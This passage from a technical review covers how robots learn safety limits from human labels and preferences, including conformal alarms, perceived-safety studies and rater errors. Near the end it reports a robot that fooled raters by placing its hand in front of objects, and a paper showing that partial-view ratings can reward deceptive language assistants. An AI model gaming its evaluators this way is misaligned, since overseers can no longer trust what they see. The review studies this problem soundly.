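Some errors in a world model are easy to see, such as cars that blur or change shape, and the person can skip those clips. Two people each reviewed the same 600 pairs from the racing game, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because of such errors and partly because the clips were ambiguous. Skipping these pairs takes time but does not give the program wrong answers to learn from.

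A poor world model can still be good enough for a simple task. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the model could barely reproduce bends, yet the car trained with reasons drove only slightly worse. With 10, the car could hardly drive. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass made little difference, but changing both made the car drive much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think it had learned to stay on grey and avoid green, which differs from what people had meant by "safe".

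A world model can't reliably show dangers that are missing from the recordings, so Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures and controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. Where even one failure would be a catastrophe, they suggest treating states close to failure as unsafe. Training in the world model was safe, but someone first had to collect examples of danger, which the researchers did in the game by driving badly on purpose.

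Errors that look convincing are the most troubling. Suppose a world model underestimates a car's stopping distance by 5 metres. In one clip, the car brakes late and stops 2 metres short of an obstacle, and the viewer calls this safe. The answer is correct for the clip, but the real car would have hit the obstacle. A second viewer would give the same answer. DROPJ also uses the world model to plan the car's actions on the road, so the plans would contain the same error. Measuring the real stopping distance on an empty test track would expose the error without asking anyone a question.

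## What can be guaranteed from a few dozen human labels?

Feldman and colleagues can use 25 unsafe runs to build an alarm that misses, on average, at most a fifth of future unsafe runs. Unlike SABRE, their method doesn't require perfect labels or a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, but the alarm sometimes fails, at a rate the engineer chooses.

The alarm sounds when a quadcopter's state, which includes its position, angles and velocity, comes within a certain distance of a state at which a viewer stopped an earlier flight. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* determines that distance.

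### Where the next unsafe run ranks

Suppose every unsafe state gets a score, and a low score means that it resembles the other unsafe states. The program has 25 scores from labelled flights, and a 26th will come from a future unsafe flight. If all 26 arise in the same way, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 26 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 21 is 21/26, or about 81 per cent. If the program flags every state that scores no higher than the 21st smallest of the 25 known scores, it will catch the new unsafe state with at least that probability.

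For N known scores and a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 26 × 0.8 is 20.8, so k is 21. The argument works for any distribution of scores. It needs only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 26 scores is equally likely. Independent flights by the same controller under the same conditions satisfy this.

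The miss rate is a share of the unsafe flights only. If 52 per cent of flights become unsafe, a miss rate of 0.2 means that at most 10.4 per cent of all flights become unsafe without an alarm:

| Permitted miss rate | Score used as threshold | Most flights that become unsafe without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13th smallest | 26% |
| 0.2 | 21st smallest | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | 24th smallest | 5.2% |
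| 1/26 | 25th smallest | 2% |

The last row is the limit for 25 examples because there is no 26th known score to use. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 unsafe runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* gives a similar figure of about 1/ε examples for warning systems tuned in a simulator.

A bad controller produces unsafe examples quickly. But if a controller fails once in 100 flights, someone has to watch about 2,500 flights to find 25 unsafe ones.

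### Distance to the nearest stop

The score is the distance to the nearest stored unsafe state. Suppose the program measures only the drone's height above a table, and the viewer stopped five flights at 10, 12, 15, 21 and 30 centimetres. These stops are 2, 2, 3, 6 and 9 centimetres from their nearest neighbours. With ε at 0.2, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest distance, 9 centimetres. The alarm sounds within 9 centimetres of any stop, so the warning region runs from 1 to 39 centimetres above the table. Feldman and colleagues call this the *suspected unsafe region*.

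Strictly, the ranking argument requires the program to treat the new state like the old ones. This means including the new state when looking for each old state's nearest neighbour, and so recalculating the threshold every time the drone moves. Feldman and colleagues proved that the program can skip this. Adding a state can only bring an old state's nearest neighbour closer, so distances calculated without it are the same or larger, and the resulting region is at least as big as it needs to be. The program can therefore calculate the threshold once, before the flight, and use every unsafe example both to define the region and to calibrate it. The region is only slightly too big. With 25 examples and ε at 0.2, the average chance of catching a new unsafe state is between 81 and 85 per cent.

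In the table example, a drone half a centimetre above the table would be outside the warning region. Using states from safe flights corrects this, by making the score the distance to the nearest unsafe state minus the distance to the nearest safe one. If safe flights passed at 36 and 45 centimetres, the threshold becomes 3 and the region becomes everything below 34.5 centimetres. This includes the last centimetre above the table and excludes the heights known to be safe, and the guarantee still holds. In the experiments, Feldman and colleagues used squared distances, which give the region flat sides that a motion planner can easily treat as obstacles.

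The program can also display a *p-value*, the smallest permitted miss rate at which the alarm would stay silent. It rises as the flight becomes more like past unsafe ones. The first version of the paper described it as the probability that a human labeller would raise a flag, but the revised version rightly omits this. A p-value of 0.3 means that the drone's state is closer to a known unsafe state than about 30 per cent of the unsafe states are to each other. The chance of danger also depends on how often safe flights pass through similar states, so it could be much lower or higher than 30 per cent.

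### Unknown obstacles

In the first experiment, the labels came from a simulator rather than a person. A simulated quadcopter used model predictive control to fly to a goal without knowing where the obstacles were, and the simulator labelled a flight unsafe if the quadcopter hit one. This happened in 52 per cent of flights. Feldman and colleagues collected flights until they had 25 collisions, set ε to 0.2, and then ran 50 new flights, ending each at the first alarm. The first version of the paper reports two collisions in these 50 flights, and the revised version reports none. The guarantee would have allowed about five. The result was better partly because the alarm can sound anywhere on the way to the obstacle, whereas the proof relies only on the final state.

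They also built the alarm from 20 fresh sets of flights and tested it on 500 others. On average, collisions without an alarm stayed within the guaranteed limit for every ε they tried.

The paper plots the false-alarm rates but doesn't give exact numbers. Using both safe and unsafe states produced fewer false alarms than using unsafe states alone. An alarm based only on the distance from safe states did badly, because a flight from a new starting point can be far from every recorded flight without being dangerous.

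They compared their method with a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. These classifiers have no built-in way to set the miss rate. Calibrating them with ordinary conformal prediction meant holding back 10 of the 25 unsafe flights, so the miss rate could not be set below 1/11. At equal miss rates, the nearest-neighbour alarm gave about as many false alarms as a random forest that gave safe and unsafe examples equal total weight, and fewer than all the other classifiers.

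### A gate seen through a camera

The second experiment used a person's judgements. A neural network steered a quadcopter through a gate using camera images, in a photorealistic simulation of a real room. One of the authors watched 200 recorded flights and stopped 45 of them, each time once convinced that the drone had veered too far to get through the gate. "Unsafe" therefore meant that the drone was about to fail at its task.

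Each image consisted of 7,500 numbers, which the program compressed to 400 before measuring distances. It learned this compression only from safe flights, because learning from the unsafe examples would have undermined the ranking argument.

Feldman and colleagues built the alarm 20 times, each time from a random selection of 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, and tested it on the rest. They tried four ways of compressing the images. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four, but the number of false alarms varied. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and a nonlinear version of it gave the fewest. CLIP, a large pretrained image model, came next, and a small neural network trained on the safe flights did poorly. A bad measure of similarity doesn't break the guarantee, but the program has to raise the alarm more often to keep it.

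### Handing over to a backup

An alarm can also trigger a backup controller. The model predictive controller already plans several steps ahead, so the program can check the plan as well as the current state:

1. If any planned state is in the warning region, the backup takes over.
2. The backup finds the recorded safe flight nearest to the drone's current state, choosing only among flights that never entered the region. It steers towards that flight while keeping out of the region.
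3. It hands control back when the drone is close to the safe flight and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or when a time limit runs out.

In the simulated obstacle course, the collision rate when using the backup was 6 per cent in the first version of the paper, with ε at 0.1, and 14 per cent in the revised version.

A simpler design forbids the original controller from entering the region. This gave a collision rate of 36 per cent in one set of 50 flights, and lowering ε did not help. The constraint makes flights crowd along the edges of the region, where collisions are more likely and few of the labelled flights had gone.

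The hardware experiment again began with human labels. One author watched 100 simulated flights in a copy of the test room and stopped 52 of them when the drone passed low over a table or tried to go under it, flew through a ladder, or came too near a gate. Feldman and colleagues set ε to 0.096 because 0.096 × 52 per cent is 5 per cent, their target failure rate.

They then flew a real quadcopter 30 times, five times on each of six routes. It rose higher over the table, went around the ladder and did not get stuck near the gate. Feldman and colleagues show on video that on one route no alarm sounded and the original controller flew the whole way. On another route, one of the five flights headed for the middle of the ladder before turning aside.

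These flights show that the backup can work on a real drone, but they can't confirm the 5 per cent target. Feldman and colleagues compared the flights with simulations of the original controller, not with real flights of it, and did not report how many of the 30 a viewer would have stopped. Even 30 perfect flights would be weak evidence, since a controller that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 21 per cent chance of completing 30 in a row. Engineers also learn less from five repetitions of one route than from five different routes.

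### False alarms and late alarms

The guarantee alone doesn't make a warning useful, because an alarm that sounds at random in four out of five flights also has a miss rate of 20 per cent.

Engineers can limit false alarms instead by calibrating on successful runs. *FailureSpot* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, does this with labels that mark when each failure began. The threshold controls how often a successful run triggers the alarm, but not how many failures the detector misses. Other recent systems calibrate on failures, as Feldman and colleagues do. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses runs in which a robot spilled a bottle to decide when a fallback controller should step in, and *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates an image classifier on states that break a constraint.

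An alarm that sounds at the last possible moment also counts as a success under the guarantee. If the label marks the collision itself, that moment is the impact. A viewer who stops flights early leaves some time to react, but how much depends on the viewer.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) includes the lead time in the guarantee. The researchers simulated a manoeuvre by a test aircraft whose exact handling was unknown, and collected 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached a limit of 0.5 g. They stored the readings from a quarter of a second before each run reached the limit. The alarm predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares this prediction with the predictions for the stored examples. An alarm less than a quarter of a second before the limit is reached counts as a miss. In tests on 500 simulated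 runs, the miss rate stayed within the permitted level.

The alarm separated safe from unsafe runs better than every alternative except one that used the acceleration limit directly, so an engineer who can write down the limit should use it. The labels were automatic, and the paper leaves labels from pilots' interventions to future work. A quarter of a second of warning is about as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal, so a pilot would have almost no time left to act.

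### One set of labels

The permitted miss rate is an average over all the sets of flights a viewer might have labelled, but an engineer has only one set. In ordinary conformal prediction, which calibrates on held-out examples, the variation between sets is known. With 25 such examples and ε at 0.2, the miss rate averages 19 per cent, but it exceeds 20 per cent for about four sets in ten and 33 per cent for one in twenty. To be 97 per cent sure of staying below 20 per cent, the engineer would have to use the 24th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 21st, and accept more false alarms.

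These figures don't carry over exactly to the method of Feldman and colleagues, because it uses *full* conformal prediction, in which the same examples define the region and calibrate it. Bian and Barber (2022) proved in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that full conformal prediction can't guarantee anything about a single set of examples without further assumptions. In their worst case, with ε at 0.2 and large sets of examples, about one set in five leads to predictions that are almost always wrong and the rest lead to predictions that are almost always right, so the average still meets the guarantee.

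That worst case requires a specially constructed learning algorithm. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) suggests studying the kinds of score people use in practice, which may give better results. Feldman and colleagues repeated their calibration 1,000 times on artificial data with 30 unsafe points. The miss rate varied between repetitions, and its average matched the theory's prediction.

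### New conditions and changing standards

The labelled flights also have to represent future ones. Suppose half the labelled failures happened at the table and half at the ladder, and the alarm missed 20 per cent of them overall. If all the misses happened at the table, the alarm missed 40 per cent of the failures there. If 80 per cent of failures in use happen at the table, the overall miss rate would rise to 0.8 × 40, or 32 per cent. It would fall instead if the alarm worked better at the table than at the ladder. Feldman and colleagues derive a bound on such shifts for failures that come from a mixture of sources. The same calculation applies to labels from several people if the mix of people changes.

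A single viewer doesn't have to be perfectly consistent for the guarantee to hold. If they sometimes stop a flight at 20 centimetres above the table and sometimes at 30, and keep varying in the same way, their past and future stops still come from the same distribution. The guarantee fails if their standards change, for example because they become more cautious after seeing a crash.

The warning region is a set of positions in one room, so if someone moves the ladder, the alarm still goes off near the ladder's old position. Feldman and colleagues suggest measuring the surroundings relative to the drone, so that it could learn to avoid flying under any table.

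### After the alarm starts to act

When an alarm triggers a backup, the system no longer flies as it did in the labelled runs. Feldman and colleagues point out that the original controller is in charge until the first alarm, so the guarantee holds up to that point. It doesn't cover what the backup does next. It also doesn't cover a second alarm in the same flight, because the backup may return control in a state the original controller would never have reached on its own.

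The whole system's estimated failure rate is ε times the original failure rate. This estimate is a heuristic because it assumes that the backup rarely fails once the alarm has sounded. In simulations with ten values of ε, the collision rate roughly matched the estimate.

A working backup also means that the only remaining failures are those the alarm missed. Suppose 52 of 100 flights would have become unsafe, the alarm catches 42 of them, and the backup saves all 42. The other ten fail without an alarm. Someone who studied only those ten would find a miss rate of 100 per cent, even though the alarm had performed as guaranteed. The ten failures are unlike the labelled examples, so they are useful for the next round of labelling.

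If engineers use the labels to build a new controller, they have to calibrate the alarm again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem for a car and a pedestrian. The car keeps a certain distance from the pedestrian's predicted path. If it changes how it drives, the pedestrian may react differently, and the old measurements no longer apply. The researchers therefore collect new data after each update and add a margin for the next one. For example, if pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres of the prediction and the next update can change their paths by at most 0.3 metres, the car allows for 1.5 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of margin for controllers based on barrier functions.

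The margin requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the car. Safety labels have no obvious equivalent, because a slight change in the controller can send a drone around the other side of a ladder, where the viewer might stop it in a very different place. Another method adjusts the threshold while the system runs, but according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it controls only the long-run average of misses.

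*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new controller can depart from the old one. If the new controller is never more than three times as likely as the old one to take any given action, and the old one fails in 2 per cent of single decisions, the new one fails in at most 6 per cent. The method uses recorded failures of the old controller to calculate how large this ratio can be for a chosen level of risk.

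They did not test it on robots, where a run consists of many decisions and the probability ratios for those decisions multiply. Raising the probability of each decision by 5 per cent can make a 100-step run up to 131 times as likely. The method also needs a controller that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, which a standard model predictive controller does not do.

Recalibrating with new labels avoids these restrictions but takes people's time. Labelling took about 5 to 10 hours for *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. Feldman and colleagues suggest reweighting the old examples to match a new controller or new conditions instead of collecting the data again, but they have not yet tried it.

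## Do people's answers measure safety, and whose safety?

Feldman and colleagues can guarantee that an alarm flags most of the states at which a viewer would stop the drone. If the viewer misjudges the danger, the alarm will be wrong in the same way, even though the guarantee still holds. All the other methods also depend on people's judgement, but most of their tests used a simulated evaluator with access to the true cost.

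### When to ask

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested whether it matters who decides when participants answer. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to one question: "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?"

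For one group, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the belt. The other group opened it with a button whenever they wanted. After at most 15 minutes, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe and how in control they had felt, and how demanding the work had been.

| | Question popped up | Participant chose when |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 21 | 23 |
| Answers per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
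| Share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |

People prompted by pop-ups gave more answers than people who chose when to answer, with no credible difference between the groups in mental workload or time spent per answer. But the prompted answers were almost unrelated to how safe people felt, whereas among those who chose when to answer, people who had felt safer gave more thumbs up. The strength of this link differed between the groups by 1.0 on a log-odds scale (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 1.9).

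Suppose a participant who chose when to answer gave a thumbs up 78 per cent of the time. According to the estimates, someone one unit higher on the perceived-safety scale (a unit appears to be one standard deviation) would do so about 91 per cent of the time, and someone one unit lower about 55 per cent. In the pop-up group, a one-unit change would move the share by less than one percentage point. The interval is wide, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

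The evidence on physical danger is weaker. Coroiu and colleagues took the highest threat in the five seconds before each answer, calculated from the time left until a collision. The relationship between this threat and thumbs-up answers differed by 0.16 between the groups, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35, which includes zero. According to the paper's appendix, thumbs up became slightly rarer in the pop-up group as the threat to the participant rose (−0.11), as expected. Adding 0.16 gives +0.05 for the self-timed group, which is almost no relationship. Coroiu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that self-timed answers are more sensitive to safety violations, but these estimates suggest they are less sensitive. The self-timed answers reflected how safe people felt, but neither group's answers clearly reflected how close the robot had come to hitting them.

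Two features of the design could explain the positive answers to the pop-ups. The robot stopped automatically within 1 metre of anyone, so its distance was arguably always "sufficient". The question also appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also asked about distance to "other actors", which included the other robots, so a participant could feel safe and still give a thumbs down.

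Four of the 48 people who completed the experiment gave no answers and were excluded. The paper doesn't say which group they were in, but a button is easier to forget than a pop-up. On a factory floor, a worker who never presses the button may feel safe or may just be busy, and the program can't distinguish the two. No one trained a robot on either set of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that self-timed answers lead to a better controller.

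Other studies also suggest that the end of a task is a poor time to ask people how safe they felt. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), people wearing robotic limbs felt most at risk when a limb entered the space near their body, not while it was doing its job. A rating given afterwards may also depend on how the run ended, since a near miss can look harmless in hindsight. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on memory. Ten factory workers stood still while an automated warehouse truck drove around them, and squeezed a trigger harder the more threatened they felt.

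The workers did this both in reality and in virtual reality. They felt less safe in virtual reality, rating their safety 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale. Three of them said they felt less safe there even though they knew nothing could hit them. If this holds more widely, distances learned from people in headsets will be somewhat too cautious, but ten people are too few to establish this.

Small trials like this are common. Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed the literature from 2020 to 2025, screening 199 records and keeping 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot and the researchers measured effects on both. Ten of these had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones didn't recruit the robots' intended users. Researchers mostly measured satisfaction and mental workload. Coroiu and colleagues counted only one study that measured perceived safety, although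 elsewhere in the paper they credit another of the 20 with improving it. They excluded studies that used only simulated feedback, so the share of all work in this area that measures how safe people feel must be even smaller.

### Feeling safe and being safe

People's sense of a comfortable distance doesn't fully account for how far a robot can reach. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people, who pressed a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance that felt comfortable. When the robot held its arms straight out, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres earlier than when its arms hung down. But its hands reached 45 centimetres further forward, so the nearest part of the robot ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to the person, on average, than with its arms down.

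Participants' comfort didn't always match their behaviour either. Gao and colleagues found that in a narrower room, participants reported slightly less comfort and had wider pupils, but there was no detectable change in where they stopped the robot. A program that learned only from where they stopped it would have missed this discomfort.

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to put physical and perceived safety into one formula. They staged a medical evacuation with 61 people. The robot fetched and carried 31 of them, the "casualties", while the other 30 stood by as it drove past. A safety index ran from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe):

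index = ((d − stopping distance − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

where d is the distance to the robot in metres. The researchers fitted ρ separately for each person, so that the index matched that person's ratings as closely as possible.

Suppose a person is 2 metres from a robot that is barely moving, so the part in brackets is 0.475. For this same physical risk, the index is 0.81 with the casualties' average ρ of 0.29, 0.49 with the bystanders' average of 0.97, and 0.12 with the most cautious bystander's ρ of 2.87.

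ρ measures tolerance of closeness, so a low ρ doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels safe. The casualties rated their safety lower than the bystanders did, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 5.5. But the robot came right up to them, and a middling rating at such a short distance still produces a low ρ.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that casualties felt less safe on their second exposure to the robot, based on a drop in the fitted index from 0.88 to 0.83. But the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.6 to 4.1 out of 5. These ratings are more direct evidence, and they suggest people were getting used to the robot. An engineer relying only on the index might have made the robot more cautious even though people were becoming more comfortable with it.

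Some of what makes people uneasy has little to do with distance or speed. *Robots in the City* (2026) reports a survey about robots on streets in which one man worried about humanoids because he had seen a video of one moving dangerously after a fall. A woman felt uneasy because she couldn't tell what the humanoid was for. Both concerns are reasonable, but a program with only distance and speed as inputs would have to attribute both answers to those two things.

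*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which clearer robot movements let people work out the robot's goal in a third less time but did not make them feel safer. It also describes a control method for a robot arm that reduced violations of the safety zone about tenfold, but no one measured how safe people felt.

### When people disagree

When the robot in Gao and colleagues' study had its arms down, people stopped it about 0.64 metres away on average. A robot that always kept this distance would come too close for many of them, so the researchers calculated the distance at which 80 per cent of people would not yet have stopped it. This was 0.88 metres with the arms down and 1.47 metres with the arms straight out.

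Choosing 80 per cent still leaves one person in five uncomfortable, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Sometimes the robot can avoid this choice by lowering its arms. At 1.10 metres, about 36 per cent of people would already have stopped it with its arms out, compared with 8 per cent with its arms down.

When many people's answers go into a single model, the program also has to separate what they agree on from what they don't. Lin and Brown propose a way to do this in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. They assume each person's score for a step combines a personal part, which depends on that person's goals, with a penalty of −K for anything unsafe, which is the same for everyone. If K is large enough, no personal benefit can make up for an unsafe step, so everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one.

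An engineer could fit one score to all the answers and add it to the reward for a new task. The score would rank safe runs above unsafe ones, but it would also reflect the majority's goals. If people who like to go slowly give ten times as many answers as everyone else, the score will reward going slowly even when the new task is to hurry.

Lin and Brown avoid this by combining controllers instead of scores:

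1. The program takes sets of 16 comparisons, each from one person, and a neural network summarises each set as a short code for what that person wants.
2. It trains a controller for each code. The controllers pursue different goals but all avoid what people agree is unsafe.
3. For a new task, a higher-level controller chooses among them at every step. It maximises the new reward, which contains no safety term.

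In six simulated tasks, the new method's average cost was 2 to 3 per cent of that of a controller trained on the task reward alone, and its return was 92 to 93 per cent of that of a controller that knew the penalty. Adding a pooled score with equal weight gave a cost of 5 per cent and a return of 82 per cent. When one goal supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the new method's results barely changed. The pooled method, averaged over ten weightings, got worse on both measures, and its cost rose from 35 to 45 per cent.

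All the people in these tests were simulated, and the researchers gave them the same definition of "unsafe". The paper acknowledges that whether real people agree this much is an open question. The penalty, K, was also smaller in the tests than the theory requires. In one task, a step was worth at most 1 point and people compared clips of 64 steps, so the theorem requires K to be above 128. Lin and Brown used 10, because larger penalties made training harder. A simulated person could therefore prefer a clip with an unsafe step in it if the rest was good enough. The method worked anyway, which suggests that it can tolerate some preferences like this. It was less tolerant of wrong answers. When the researchers flipped labels at random, safety got worse, while the return hardly changed.

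The outlook is worse if people agree on what is dangerous but accept different amounts of it. Suppose three passengers accept up to 2, 5 and 20 seconds of tailgating per trip. A trip must have more than 20 seconds before all three reject it for tailgating, so the shared standard is the boldest passenger's. The paper reaches the same conclusion for cost thresholds in general.

Switching between controllers can violate even this standard. In the paper's example, one controller incurs a cost of 1 on the first of two steps, and another incurs a cost of 1 on the second. Each stays within a limit of 1, but switching from the first controller to the second after one step gives a total cost of 2. Switching less often reduces the problem but makes the combined controller less flexible.

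Consensus also doesn't protect people who weren't asked. The passengers in a car can agree on how closely it should overtake a cyclist, but the cyclist bears most of the risk. Pandey and colleagues found a gap between the answers of casualties and bystanders. Because a person's role affects their answers, an engineer should collect answers from people in each role and check each group's results separately.

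### People who can't answer hundreds of questions

Answering questions is tiring, especially for some of the people who need these machines most. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis how a robot should behave while fetching things in a kitchen. The participants watched videos of the robot and tried three ways of answering, in varying order:

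| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s |
| Spoken or written comments | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparisons | stopped at 30 min |

Covering every pair required 153 comparisons. Participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them, at roughly 44 seconds each. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. On every measure of workload, participants also found the comparisons more demanding than commenting.

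The comparison puts pairwise methods at a disadvantage, because a program that chose its questions well would need far fewer than 153. Shankar and colleagues argue that even that smaller number would be too many for their participants, but they didn't test this. The questionnaire was the fastest method, though they object that someone has to write a new one for every robot and situation.

To turn comments into settings, a language model first sorts them into categories that occupational therapists use. This helps establish, for example, whether a user wants a slower robot because of muscle weakness or because it frightened them. The model then writes rules, such as keeping a medium distance normally and a larger one when approaching from the side that makes the user uncomfortable. It turns these rules into decision trees for the robot's speed, its distance and how often it announces what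 it is doing. It produces ten versions, and a second language model picks the one with the fewest faults. If that version still has faults, the system asks a person to review it.

The second model checks only the form of the rules, not whether they suit the user. Three occupational therapists checked this and agreed that the rules were safe and matched what users had asked for. The users were satisfied too, but the researchers haven't yet run the rules on a robot. All the participants could speak or type. People who can do neither would have the most trouble telling a robot to back off, and they probably can't move out of its way.

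### Mistakes with a pattern

Li, Ruan and Geng assumed error-free answers when they developed PbCRL. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) say in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that most earlier work on learning from preferences also had not examined labelling errors. Their method scores a run by its similarity to runs that people preferred, and its results were more stable than those of other methods as errors increased.

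Researchers who do test for errors usually simulate them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a set of scripted raters to yes-or-no labels. These raters get 10 or 20 per cent of labels wrong and skip 10 or 25 per cent. They can also give the most weight to the end of a clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, a near miss 20 steps before the end counts only 12 per cent as much as one on the last step.

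Random mistakes tend to cancel out when there are enough answers, but people's mistakes often have a pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated raters who made more mistakes when two runs looked alike, or when the runs differed in particular features, such as the forces at a robot's joints. They used these raters' answers to test a leading method for filtering out random errors. Its performance fell sharply in some settings, and methods with no filter did better in most settings.

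A likely reason is that such a filter rejects answers that contradict what the program has already learned. Suppose nine viewers in ten overlook a cable on the floor. Their answers agree, so the program learns that driving over the cable is fine. It then discards the tenth viewer's answer as a mistake, even though it was the only correct one.

Some answers that look like mistakes may reflect real preferences. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand. The answers contradicted the task's official reward 60 per cent of the time in one set and 55 per cent in the other, which the paper attributes to very noisy labelling. But random guesses would contradict the reward only 50 per cent of the time. Unless the first set is very small, 60 per cent suggests that people consistently preferred something the reward didn't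 measure, perhaps smoother movement. If so, an engineer who treated these answers as noise would discard information about what people wanted.

Careful viewers also make mistakes when they can't see the danger. In OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of them. From the camera's angle this looked like a successful grasp, and people approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same problem for language assistants and proves that ratings from people who see only part of a situation can reward deceptive behaviour. In small experiments, modelling what the rater could see helped. For a robot, a "safe" label from someone who couldn't see the floor would be no evidence that the floor was clear.

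### Allowing people not to answer

Many programs let people skip a question or say that two runs are about equal, but these options don't catch every doubtful answer. Li, Kethireddy and Das point out that people without expertise may not notice when two runs are too similar to compare, and may answer anyway.

When the answers set a safety limit, skipping removes information where it is most useful, because people are most likely to skip ambiguous runs and many of these are close to the limit. The scripted raters in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* skip at random, so tests with them would not show this problem. The engineer could treat a skipped run as unsafe until a second person has looked at it.

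### Physical limits underneath the learned ones

Engineers can also prevent people's answers from ever reducing physical safety. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping a separate hard limit, based on the robot's shape, speed, brakes and sensor errors, and using the distances learned from people in addition to it. The robot then keeps whichever is larger:

distance = max(physical minimum, comfortable distance)

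Suppose a truck's brakes and sensors require a gap of 0.9 metres. A worker who is comfortable at 0.6 metres still gets 0.9, and one who wants 1.8 gets 1.8. (The factory workers in Howey and colleagues' study preferred 1.5 to 2 metres.) Similarly, the kitchen robot chooses low, medium or high settings based on users' comments, while hardware limits protect against collisions whatever the users say.

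With this design, someone who underestimates a danger can't make the robot less safe than the engineer intended, but the design doesn't help with dangers the engineer overlooked. Cosner and colleagues wanted to use people's answers to reduce margins so large that their robot never reached its goal, and this design rules that out.
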